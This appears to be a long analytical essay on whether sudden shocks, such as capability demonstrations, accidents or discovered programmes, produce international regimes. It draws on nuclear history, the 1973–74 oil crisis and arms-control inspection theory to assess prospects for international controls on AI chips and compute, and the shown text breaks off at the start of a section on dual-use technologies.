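# Do sudden capability demonstrations create international regimes? Dangerous technologies and AI compute controls

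## What counts as a regime, a shock and a compute control

After a state or company publicly shows that a technology can do something alarming, other governments have sometimes agreed on international rules soon afterwards and sometimes acted alone or done nothing. Scholars of international relations disagree about how much these demonstrations contribute to the rules. Some expect rules to come in bursts after such events, while others expect them to develop slowly through bargaining, technical knowledge and workable inspection, with events affecting the timing at most. This disagreement now matters in practice because several proposals for international rules on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on controlling the specialised chips that developers need.

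Suppose a company demonstrates an AI system that breaks into well-defended computer networks without human help. Do the United States and China then accept limits on building such systems, and do they accept them because of the demonstration? The second question is harder to answer, because negotiators may already have been at work for years, and a treaty signed eighteen months after the demonstration may have little to do with it. To attribute the treaty to the demonstration, a historian needs reasons to think the rules would otherwise have come much later or not at all.

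### Regimes, treaties and organisations

An international regime is a set of principles, rules and decision procedures that states expect one another to follow in one area, whether or not a treaty records them. The definition comes from the political scientists who founded the study of regimes around 1980. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, uses a version that refers to rules "around which actor expectations converge". A rule that no government expects the others to follow is therefore not part of a regime, even if many governments have signed a treaty that contains it.

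A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Young (2012), in *Regime Theory Thirty Years On*, reserves the word "organisation" for bodies with offices, staff, a budget and legal personality. The arrangements against the spread of nuclear weapons include both. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, is an organisation. The exporting states in the Nuclear Suppliers Group also work from guidelines that are not in any treaty. The regime is the whole set of arrangements, together with the expectation that states will mostly keep to them.

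Keohane also separates regimes from one-off agreements. A deal to cut a particular tariff is an agreement that governments negotiate within a regime, the larger body of trade rules. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase to explain why governments want regimes. States could settle each problem as it arose, without regimes, if some authority fixed liability for harm, information were perfect and bargaining cost nothing. None of these conditions ever holds in world politics, so a regime can be worth having because it supplies information and lowers the cost of bargaining.

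He compares regimes to weak contracts. Governments often change, bend or break the rules, and enforcement is rarely automatic, so a single violation does not show that a regime has collapsed. He adds that a regime forms only where some agreement would benefit every essential member. Even badly frightened governments will therefore fail to form one if no available deal serves them all.

Some scholars doubt that regimes matter much. According to Young, Susan Strange and John Mearsheimer hold that international institutions merely reflect who holds power. Young himself reads thirty years of research as showing that regimes make a considerable difference under a range of conditions but never account for everything. Showing that states created a rule after a shock therefore does not show that their behavior changed.

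### Three kinds of shock

A shock is a sudden event from outside the negotiations that changes what governments believe or want. Shocks differ in what they teach.

A capability demonstration publicly shows that a technology can do something dangerous, whether or not it harms anyone. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the satellite Sputnik into orbit. The satellite was harmless, but the rocket that launched it could also carry a warhead to another continent, and American officials understood this at once. Governments learn from a demonstration that a capability is possible and that a particular rival has it, which may make them want to limit the technology but may equally make them want to acquire it.

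An accident causes unintended harm. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Governments already knew that reactors were possible and owned many of them, but they learned from the accident that a failure in one country could contaminate its neighbours. Rivals can share an interest in preventing accidents even when they have no shared interest in giving up a weapon.

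The discovery of a hidden programme reveals that a state has secretly been doing what it promised not to do. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found a large effort to enrich uranium for weapons, although Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted IAEA inspections at the sites it declared. Such a discovery exposes weak checks on a rule that already exists, so it is poor evidence about how regimes begin but much better evidence about how they acquire stronger inspection.

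Some events are hard to classify. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima killed tens of thousands of people, but it was a demonstration rather than an accident, because the harm was deliberate and other governments learned that the bomb worked. Some demonstrations are also less external than they look, because a government can time a test to influence talks already under way.

### Seven possible outcomes

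After a shock, governments can end up in any of seven positions, ordered roughly by how much rivals commit to one another.

| Outcome | What governments accept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No response | Nothing beyond expressions of concern | Any event that leaves law and policy as they were |
| Domestic rules | One state regulates companies on its own territory | US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which made AI developers report very large training runs (revoked in 2025) |
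| Unilateral denial | One state withholds a technology from others and accepts no limit on itself | US controls on chip exports to China, October 2022 |
| Communication channel | Rivals agree on how to talk, and the technology stays unrestricted | The Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 |
| Supplier regime | The states that make a technology coordinate what they export and on what conditions | The Nuclear Suppliers Group |
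| Binding shared limit | Rivals accept the same restriction, with little means of checking | The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
| Shared limit with verification | Rivals accept the same restriction and let others check that they keep it | The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |

The order does not imply a sequence in time, and a higher place does not mean a larger effect. An export ban can have a larger effect than a hotline, but a ban that one state imposes alone is not an international regime, because no other state has agreed to it. A supplier regime does qualify, even though its purpose is to restrict outsiders. Keohane observes that some regimes, including cartels, exist precisely to impose costs on states that do not belong. A communication channel is a borderline case because it sets a procedure but no rule about the technology.

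Writers on AI often use "governance" for everything from joint declarations to inspected treaties, which hides most of what is in dispute. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised serious risks from advanced AI and promised further meetings but placed no limits on anyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare and destroy their stocks and to admit international inspectors. If both count as governance, the view that shocks create regimes is almost automatically confirmed, because nearly any frightening event yields a joint statement within a few months. If only inspected treaties count, the view that regimes develop gradually is easier to defend, because inspection arrangements take years to negotiate whatever prompted the talks. A declaration like Bletchley's belongs under "no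 response", or under channels if the meetings continue and rivals attend them.

Verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement, has its own place on the scale for a similar reason. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection body, and then ran a very large secret weapons programme for years.

### What compute is

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, the procedures that turn data into a working model. Most compute comes from AI chips, which descend from graphics processors that were first built to draw images on screens. These chips suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. Developers wire thousands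 of them together in data centres.

A model learns during training, when chips pass large quantities of text or other data through it and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, so developers have bought more of it. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew about 350 million-fold over thirteen years.

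Running a finished model, or inference, takes far less compute than training it. One copy may need only a few dozen chips, where training needed tens of thousands. But a popular service runs a great many copies, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference took most of the world's AI compute. The balance differs at the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half for serving users. Limits on chips can therefore constrain large training runs and mass-market services, but will do little to stop a thief from running one copy of a stolen model.

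Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in arithmetic operations (FLOP) and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take roughly 29,000 of these chips 100 days. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. If all of it could work on one job, the same run would take under two days, so a threshold fixed in law can quickly become outdated.

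Export officials prefer to measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a US rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply covered chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100s. On the assumptions above, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the rule covers access to far less computing power than the largest training runs use.

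### Why chips are easier to control than software

Anyone who obtains an algorithm or a set of model weights can copy it at almost no cost, and no government can recall the copies. Sastry and colleagues cite the failed American attempt to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip is a physical object that only one user can occupy at a time, and whoever holds it can cut off a user's access. Inspectors can count chips and read their specifications. The large data centres that house them are the size of several football fields, draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes and need building permits.

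Very few firms can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, whereas the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list have between 6 and 59 each, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Ownership is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's calculation.

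The weak point of compute controls seems to be finding chips that are already hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owning company but had located the buildings for only about 15%. It was looking only for large sites, so a determined intelligence service would do better. If improved algorithms let developers reach a dangerous capability with fewer chips, inspectors would have to find sites closer in size to an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that efforts to detect hidden chips would fail before efforts to track new chips or monitor declared ones.

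The advantage may also be temporary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* warns that chip-making will not stay concentrated indefinitely, and these controls depend on that concentration. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less useful if more compute stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

### Denial and shared limits

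Controls on AI chips can serve either unilateral denial or a shared limit. The United States chose unilateral denial in October 2022, when it blocked sales to China of the most capable AI chips and the equipment for making them but left American companies free to train models of any size. A shared limit would restrict American companies too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft treaty, would cap training compute for every member, gather existing chips into monitored sites and initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to them. It also contains export controls, but these apply to states that stay outside the treaty.

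Belfield's plan falls between the two. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. The agreement would be more of a shared limit if the exporting states, above all the United States, submitted to the same certification.

The two policies also differ in what each side must be able to see. A state that practises denial needs to know where its exports end up. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into controlling new chips, finding hidden ones and making sure that monitored ones are not used for anything forbidden. They place export controls entirely within the first task. Parties to a verified limit need all three, and would have to let inspectors from a rival or an international agency into their data centres.

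## The case that sudden demonstrations create regimes

The idea that a demonstration could bring rivals to accept a shared limit predates the first nuclear explosion. On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the United States tested an atomic bomb in New Mexico, a committee of seven scientists on the bomb project in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished a memorandum to the Secretary of War. The Franck Report, as it is now known, proposed that the United States explode a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, before deciding whether to use one on Japan.

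Franck and his colleagues expected the American monopoly to be short. Physicists in other countries, including the Soviet Union, understood the basic science, and no country could control all the world's uranium. They guessed that rivals would catch up in three or four years. After that, they argued, only an international agreement could protect American cities, and other governments would have to trust the country that proposed it. A state that had built the bomb in secret and dropped it without warning would struggle to persuade them that it wanted to abolish such weapons.

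The committee also considered two methods of control. Governments could ration uranium ore, or they could allow more mining but track every pound mined. Either way, inspectors would follow a physical input, much as they would follow chips under proposals for compute controls. The scientists did not think a signed agreement would be enough without effective checks.

They warned that an unlimited arms race would begin at once if no agreement followed soon after the demonstration, so anyone who thought agreement unlikely had a reason to keep the bomb secret for longer. In effect, they recommended a demonstration only to a government that was also ready to make a serious offer of an agreement.

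Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, forwarded the memorandum with a covering note disagreeing with it. He feared that without military use of the bomb, the world might never accept the national sacrifices that lasting security required. In July, Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, wrote to Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, that use in combat might even be the best way to convince people that the next war would be fatal. A panel of four senior scientists, including Compton, had by then advised that they could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war, though their judgement was more about Japan than about international control.

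Franck and Compton both expected a frightening event to make control possible, but disagreed about how frightening it had to be. Only the harsher version of this idea was tested, when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The American proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan, failed the following year because of Soviet opposition.

### Young's hypothesis and the polar cases

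Four decades later Young, in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), turned the intuition into a hypothesis about bargaining. He described states negotiating by consensus, with only a rough idea of what each possible deal would be worth to them. Such talks tend to stall, because any state whose agreement matters can hold out for better terms, and delegations lose sight of the problem while they manoeuvre. Young proposed that outside shocks or crises raise the chance of success by breaking these deadlocks. His examples included the Chernobyl accident and the discovery of the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Because he claimed only that shocks make success more likely, the hypothesis is not refuted by a regime that forms without a shock or by a single shock that produces no regime.

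He also warned that shocks may affect existing regimes differently. In the 1980s the number of northern fur seals fell sharply, and many American animal-rights advocates concluded that the international seal regime was inadequate. The United States then refused to ratify a protocol that would have extended the regime, which suggests that an alarming discovery can also help end one.

Young and Osherenko (1993) compiled five case histories in *Polar politics* to test hypotheses of this kind. The cases were the fur seal convention of 1911, the Svalbard treaty of 1920, the polar bear agreement of 1973, the ozone protocol of 1987 and the efforts to deal with Arctic haze, which produced no regime of their own. The ozone case fits the shock hypothesis best, since scientists reported the hole in 1985 and governments agreed to cut the responsible chemicals two years later. The polar bear case fits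 poorly, since five Arctic states reached that agreement after years of quiet work among scientists and no single event seems to have driven them.

Svalbard is the oddest of the five cases. The outbreak of the First World War halted the talks for six years, and the regime of 1920 differed radically from the proposals of 1914 (Levy, Young and Zurn 1995, *The Study of International Regimes*). The war, the largest shock of the five, thus stopped one negotiation and later helped to produce a different settlement.

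Levy and his co-authors concluded from studies like these that states arrive at regimes by several routes, so a search for conditions that every successful case must meet will probably be fruitless. This counts against the claim that regimes always need shocks, but not against Young's more modest claim that shocks make regimes more likely. Five cases are far too few to measure a change in probability.

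### Punctuated equilibrium

In 1984 Stephen Krasner, another founder of regime studies, borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould to describe how institutions change over long periods. Gould used it for long stretches of stability in the fossil record broken by short bursts of change. Krasner argued that politicians compete for benefits within the existing rules in settled times, but fight over the rules themselves in a crisis. The winners set up arrangements that he thought last long after the crisis because people come to depend on them.

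Colgan, Keohane and Van de Graaf (2011) applied this idea to the organisations that deal with oil and energy in *Punctuated equilibrium in the energy regime complex*. They reasoned that governments put up with existing institutions until results fall well below what they expect. Oil importers become dissatisfied when prices rise sharply, and exporters when prices slump. In their account, institutions change only when enough powerful states are dissatisfied at the same time and react in a similar way. They call dissatisfaction necessary for change but not sufficient.

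They divided the years from 1965 to 2010 into eight periods and used oil prices and major events to infer who should have been pressing for change in each. The record matched these expectations in seven periods. Importers created institutions when prices were high, and nobody created any when prices were moderate, as in 1988–90 and 1999–2002. The exception was 1982–87, when prices fell steeply but exporters did little, perhaps because two of the most important, Iran and Iraq, were at war.

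The seven matches out of eight are weaker evidence than the count suggests. The paper describes its work as an interpretation of history rather than a test, and it deliberately leaves the threshold for dissatisfaction loose. It counts the Latin American energy organisation OLADE, founded in November 1973, among the matches, although it reports that talks on OLADE had been under way for months before the oil crisis. It also finds roughly equal amounts of stability and innovation, a less abrupt pattern than Krasner's term suggests.

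Their account of the International Renewable Energy Agency is more persuasive. Proposals for such an agency went back at least to 1980, and the German politician Hermann Scheer had campaigned for one since 1990. In 2004, 154 government representatives met in Germany to discuss renewable energy and adopted a declaration that did not mention such an agency. Governments founded it only in January 2009, almost two decades into Scheer's campaign and after several years of high and rising oil prices and lobbying by European wind-turbine makers. Still, oil prices rose over several years, so the case is better evidence that dissatisfaction matters than that suddenness does.

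### From shock to agreement: oil in 1973 and 1974

The founding of the International Energy Agency (IEA) is probably the best example outside war to support the shock-driven model. In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, Arab oil producers cut output and embargoed the United States and the Netherlands for supporting Israel. By December, world oil supply had fallen by about 9%. Thirteen months after the embargo began, sixteen industrialised countries agreed to create the IEA to help them cope with future shortages. This was very fast, as Levy and colleagues note that states often take two decades or more to agree on a regime. In the model, five effects of a shock speed up agreement, and the oil case supports some of them better than others.

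**Beliefs.** An Arab oil embargo in 1967 failed largely because American producers could raise their output. By 1971 Texas regulators were allowing all-out production, and the United States had no spare capacity left. Specialists could have worked out the danger from published figures, but many politicians learned of it when queues formed at filling stations. *Understanding Crisis-Induced Change in Global Governance* (Iaydjiev, 2014), a study of the 2008 financial crisis, argues that a severe crisis can also make governments unsure of their own interests. They may then consider arrangements they would earlier have dismissed.

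**Leaders' agendas.** Before 1973 the main oil consumers saw no need for a separate energy organisation. In December 1973 the American Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, proposed joint action, and in February 1974 he gathered ministers from the main consuming countries in Washington. Attention from senior politicians helps because they can trade concessions across subjects, but it does not last. According to Colgan and colleagues' count, the leaders of the G7 group of large economies made 25 commitments on energy at their 1980 summit, after a second jump in oil prices, and none in 1984 or 1985.

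A danger is common knowledge when every government knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on. At Potsdam in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies, but Truman did not know this. Both men therefore knew of the bomb but could not treat it as a shared problem. A test in front of Soviet observers, as the Franck Report had proposed, would have removed the uncertainty about what each side knew.

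Suppose, for example, that two governments each choose whether to restrain themselves. Each gets 3 if both do, 0 if it alone does, and 1 if it doesn't. If a government thinks the other will choose restraint with probability *p*, its expected payoff from restraint is 3*p*, which is more than 1 only when *p* is above one third. Both governments may be privately alarmed and still refuse restraint, because neither knows that the other is alarmed. A public demonstration can raise *p* for both at once, even if it doesn't change their payoffs.

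Now suppose a government gets 4 if it keeps a free hand while the other holds back, perhaps because it would win the technology outright. A free hand is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than 3*p*. Making the danger common knowledge no longer helps by itself, and the governments need a way to detect and punish cheating. A demonstration could still help if it convinced both governments that winning alone would be dangerous too. If the payoff from winning alone fell from 4 to 2, restraint would again be the better choice whenever *p* was above one half. Whether an alarming AI demonstration could lead the United States and China to limit compute probably depends on how it changes the value each places on winning alone. Evidence that a rival is close to a powerful system may well raise that value.

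The oil importers were closer to the first situation. In the autumn of 1973, some pressed their oil companies for preferential treatment, others restricted exports, and companies from the larger countries bid up prices. Each government could see the others doing this and raising costs for everyone. Emergency stocks made more sense if every country held them, though each could still hope to rely on its neighbours' reserves. The IEA's founders therefore required every member to hold stocks, at first equal to 60 days of net imports and soon 90, and required the major oil companies to share data.

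**Domestic opponents.** *Domestic and International Sources of Cooperation* (Milner 1989) examines oil politics in the 1940s and the 1970s. Washington and London signed a petroleum agreement in 1944, but independent American producers fought it and the Senate never approved it. Congress was much more willing to support cooperation after the 1973 oil embargo. In 1975 it authorised a strategic oil reserve and gave companies an antitrust defence for cooperating under the IEA's emergency plans. It is hard to say how much of the difference came from the embargo, because by then the United States had also turned from an oil exporter into a large importer.

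**A deadline** is the weakest part of the explanation. Arab producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974, eight months before the agreement, so the negotiators were not working against a fixed date. The oil price, about four times its prewar level, kept up the pressure. A deadline mattered more to Franck, who wanted an agreement before any rival finished a bomb.

Any of these effects can fail to appear. If each had an 80% chance of following the one before, all five would occur only about a third of the time. A supporter of the model can therefore believe that most regimes come from shocks even if most shocks produce no regime.

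The founding of the International Energy Agency is limited evidence about how rivals respond to a crisis, because none of its sixteen founders was a military rival of another. The oil exporters that had caused the crisis accepted no new obligation, and France refused to join until 1992 because it wanted good relations with the Arab states. The embargo led states on the same side of a dispute to insure one another against shortages, which is much easier than getting opponents to accept limits. Colgan and colleagues add that, as of 2011, the agency had never activated its formal system for sharing oil in an emergency.

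### Whether major change requires a crisis

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, an October 2026 review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) wrote that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis," a stronger claim than that crisis makes such change more likely. He points to the League of Nations after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, and the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He adds that the taboo against chemical weapons owes much to the trenches of 1914–18. Iaydjiev gives a similar list that also includes economic institutions, from the Bretton Woods system after the Great Depression to the G20 summits in 2008.

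These lists are weaker evidence than they look because they include only crises that led to institutions. Most of the entries are also wars and economic collapses, which are far more severe than a demonstration that harms nobody. The delays vary widely too. Governments agreed on the League within months of the armistice, but the IAEA began work twelve years after Hiroshima, which left plenty of time for other causes to play a part.

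Chesterman has reservations. He cites the ozone protocol as a sign that governments can sometimes act quickly, but they have found it very hard to act on climate change, even though it is already a crisis and scientists largely agree about it. He considers AI harder still, because it moves fast and governments don't agree about the danger or have much will to coordinate. Alarm can also fade. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the Bletchley summit of 2023 but had renamed both within two years, and by then the summits had dropped "safety" from their title. In a footnote, he allows that fears about cybersecurity after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model showed signs of changing governments' calculations by mid-2026.

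Chesterman mainly doubts that a crisis would change much if it alarmed only diplomats, because private firms now decide which advanced AI systems to build and when to release them. After 1945, by contrast, governments owned the bombs and the laboratories. He notes that states still have real power over some inputs, citing American export controls on chips as an example.

### What a shock leaves undecided

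Even a shock that frightens everyone does not determine which rules governments adopt. After the 1973 oil embargo, importers could have formed a buyers' cartel, made separate deals with the Arab states, or set up a scheme for sharing stocks. Kissinger at first wanted an organisation openly directed against the exporters, but the Europeans and Japanese, who were more vulnerable to a cut in supplies, refused. A dramatic AI failure would leave governments even more options, including a cap on training compute, tighter denial of chips to rivals, or a crash programme of their own. If something other than the shock determines a regime's rules, a critic can reasonably ask how much the shock explains.

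Defenders of the model can reply that it was meant to explain only why governments adopt rules at all and why they do so in one year rather than another, not what the rules contain. Colgan and colleagues treat the form of the response as a separate question, which depends on whether the dissatisfied states want the same thing. If they do, they adapt an existing institution, and if they are divided, either they do nothing or some of them create a new one.

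The IEA followed the first path. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of rich countries, had inherited measures for stockpiling and sharing oil from its predecessor, but they applied only to its European members. The IEA's founders placed the new agency inside the OECD and built on the same methods, this time with the United States and Japan. The methods had existed for more than a decade, but it took the embargo to bring in these two countries, the largest importers.

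Some shocks also point to an obvious remedy. A cut in supplies points to emergency stocks, and a reactor accident that a government conceals from its neighbours points to a duty to notify them. Young argued in his 1989 article that negotiators agree more easily when one solution stands out in this way. The atomic bomb had no such obvious remedy, and Franck's committee had to reason its way to controls on uranium.

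Rules chosen in a hurry can last for a long time. In 2011 the IEA still distributed votes largely according to its members' 1973 oil imports, despite several attempts at reform in the 1990s. By then China imported more oil than France and Italy together, but it could not join because only OECD members can. Punctuated equilibrium predicts this rigidity. It also implies that the plan most readily available during a crisis may bind governments for decades, even if officials designed it for a different problem.

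## The case that regimes form gradually

The oil-sharing methods that importing countries adopted in 1974 were already more than ten years old. Supporters of the gradual model regard this as typical. They can accept that frightening events get governments' attention, but attention alone doesn't produce an agreement that rivals will sign or a way to check that they comply.

### The cost of bargaining

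A regime makes bargaining easier because later deals can reuse its procedures, but setting it up takes effort. Keohane therefore expects regimes only where making deals separately would take more effort than creating a regime and making the same deals within it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-off deal takes 10 units of effort, a deal within a regime takes 4, and setting up the regime takes 30. Five deals take 50 units either way, so the regime saves effort only from the sixth deal. Demand for regimes grows with what Keohane calls issue density, the number and importance of the linked questions in one area. A capability demonstration may raise only one large question, and governments could find it easier to settle that with a single agreement.

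Governments also need to know how badly a partner wants a deal and whether it would keep its word in bad times. Officials learn this mostly through long, routine contact with one another. Keohane infers that secretive governments will find it harder to take part in regimes, which is discouraging for any AI agreement that includes China.

Two of his remarks suggest that a shock could even do harm. Governments struggle to put together a package that benefits every essential party, especially when time is short, as in a sudden military threat. When an issue becomes prominent in one country's domestic politics, other governments find it harder to predict what that country will do, so they see more risk in cooperating with it. An existing regime eases the first problem, because members can help one another at once and expect the favour to be returned later.

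Keohane deduced all this from economic theory and left others to test it. His main examples are trade and monetary rules among market economies, most of them allies, so the argument may apply poorly to military rivals.

### Experts and nuclear learning

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, what counts as evidence and what governments should do. If such experts advise several governments, those governments may reach the same diagnosis before they start negotiating. Haas thought leaders often turn to experts after a shock, so a diagnosis that took years to develop can gain influence quickly.

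Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control in the same year. Around 1960, American strategists and scientists worked out that both superpowers would be safer if neither could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. This meant that missile defences could be dangerous, because a country protected from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, Kosygin rejected it. Soviet scientists were meanwhile hearing the same argument from American colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences. It is hard to say how much the experts contributed, since Soviet leaders also had reason to fear an expensive race against better American technology.

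Joseph Nye's *Nuclear Learning and U.S.-Soviet Security Regimes* (1987) distinguishes simple learning, in which leaders find better means to the same goals, from complex learning, in which they revise the goals. In his account, the superpowers ended up with a patchwork of partial regimes after four decades of uneven learning about matters such as the effects of nuclear weapons, the risk of losing control of them and their spread to other countries.

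Nye counted crises among the things leaders learned from, so his account isn't purely gradual. But Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the Cold War's false alarms and human errors did much to make governments more open to arms control. These cases are an imperfect test of the effect of public demonstrations, because some of them, including a Soviet false alarm in September 1983, stayed secret for years.

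### New rules on top of old ones

James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen argued in 2010 that scholars pay too much attention to moments when institutions break down and too little to the slow changes in between. One such change is layering, in which reformers add new rules to old ones, often because defenders of the old rules can block repeal but not additions. Another is conversion, in which people put existing rules to new uses, which is easier when the wording leaves room for interpretation.

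The organisation behind the International Energy Agency changed through both conversion and layering. European governments founded it in 1948 to administer American Marshall Plan aid. In 1961 they joined with the United States and Canada to convert it into the OECD, a general forum on economic policy. In 1974 some of its members added the energy agency as a new layer.

Levy and colleagues expect regimes that can revise their own rules to learn and solve problems better in the long run. The ozone treaties, which governments tightened several times, are an example. A regime without a procedure for revising its rules may still manage a stable conflict, as the arrangements for divided Berlin did, but it can break when circumstances change.

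American controls on AI chips have also grown by layering, from limits on exports in 2022 to limits on remote access in 2026. But these controls are unilateral, and the United States and China have no shared limit on compute to which new rules could be added. Mahoney and Thelen's ideas therefore explain how existing regimes grow more fully than how rivals start one.

### Why rivals refuse inspections

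The need for inspection is probably the best argument for the gradual model, because it can block an agreement that both sides want. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, although rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome that an arms race would produce and keep the money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, so they ask why states refuse.

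Their answer is that inspectors see more than they came to see. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. In their model, one state might arm secretly, while the other can attack it, build up its own arms or offer a deal. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors. An agreement then has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency.** The inspecting state must be likely enough to detect cheating that the other state is better off complying. The necessary level of monitoring is higher if a secret programme could succeed quickly or would shift power a long way. A limit of a hundred warheads therefore needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.
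- **Security.** The inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

If spies and satellites alone provide enough transparency, the states can agree without inspections. Otherwise they can agree only if some level of monitoring is both high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe for the inspected state.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the inspected state gains 6 if it cheats undetected and loses 4 if the other side catches it. If inspectors detect cheating with probability *q*, the state will comply when 6(1 − *q*) is no more than 4*q*, so *q* must be at least 60%. The inspecting state gets 5 from keeping the deal. Attacking or racing ahead with what its inspectors have learned would be worth 2 + 4*q* to it, because better inspections also reveal more weaknesses. It will therefore keep the deal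 as long as *q* is no more than 75%. Any probability of detection between 60% and 75% will support a deal.

If the banned weapons instead sit beside the country's air defences, the same visits reveal more, and exploiting what they reveal is worth 2 + 6*q*. The safe maximum falls to 50%, while compliance still requires 60%. No level of inspection meets both requirements, even though both states would prefer the deal to an arms race.

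In the full model, the states also bargain over the terms. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm. Surprisingly, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting it was to cheat. In the example, if the gain from cheating rose from 6 to 96, the required detection rate would rise only to 96%, which more inspectors could achieve.

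### Evidence from past negotiations

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties, which had no inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so foreign governments could count them without inspectors. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could switch to military work quickly. Inspections had worked in Germany after 1919, but Britain refused to accept them itself. According to Coe and Vaynman, British officials feared that inspectors would discover how low their military stocks had fallen, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

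In Iraq in the 1990s, the problem extended to Saddam Hussein's personal safety. The office that hid the country's weapons programmes also protected him, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors had to examine both the office and the palaces while the United States was trying to overthrow him and after the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complies, but Iraq's experience shows why a government might not trust one. An international agency for AI would face the same suspicion.

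The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles shows how better inspection methods can help. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round, it proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders also decided that their military opposed inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets.

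Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power between the two rounds could also explain this last change, since a leader who wanted an agreement had good reason to dismiss the objections. Jane Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a larger role. According to its New Books Network page, she argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

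Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that spending resulted from the inspection problem. Governments that oppose a treaty for other reasons can also use security as an excuse, although many of the British and American statements Coe and Vaynman cite come from internal documents, where officials had less reason to pretend.

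### Technologies with civilian uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines which technologies make the inspection problem worst. Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so the paper compares technologies on two features that vary.

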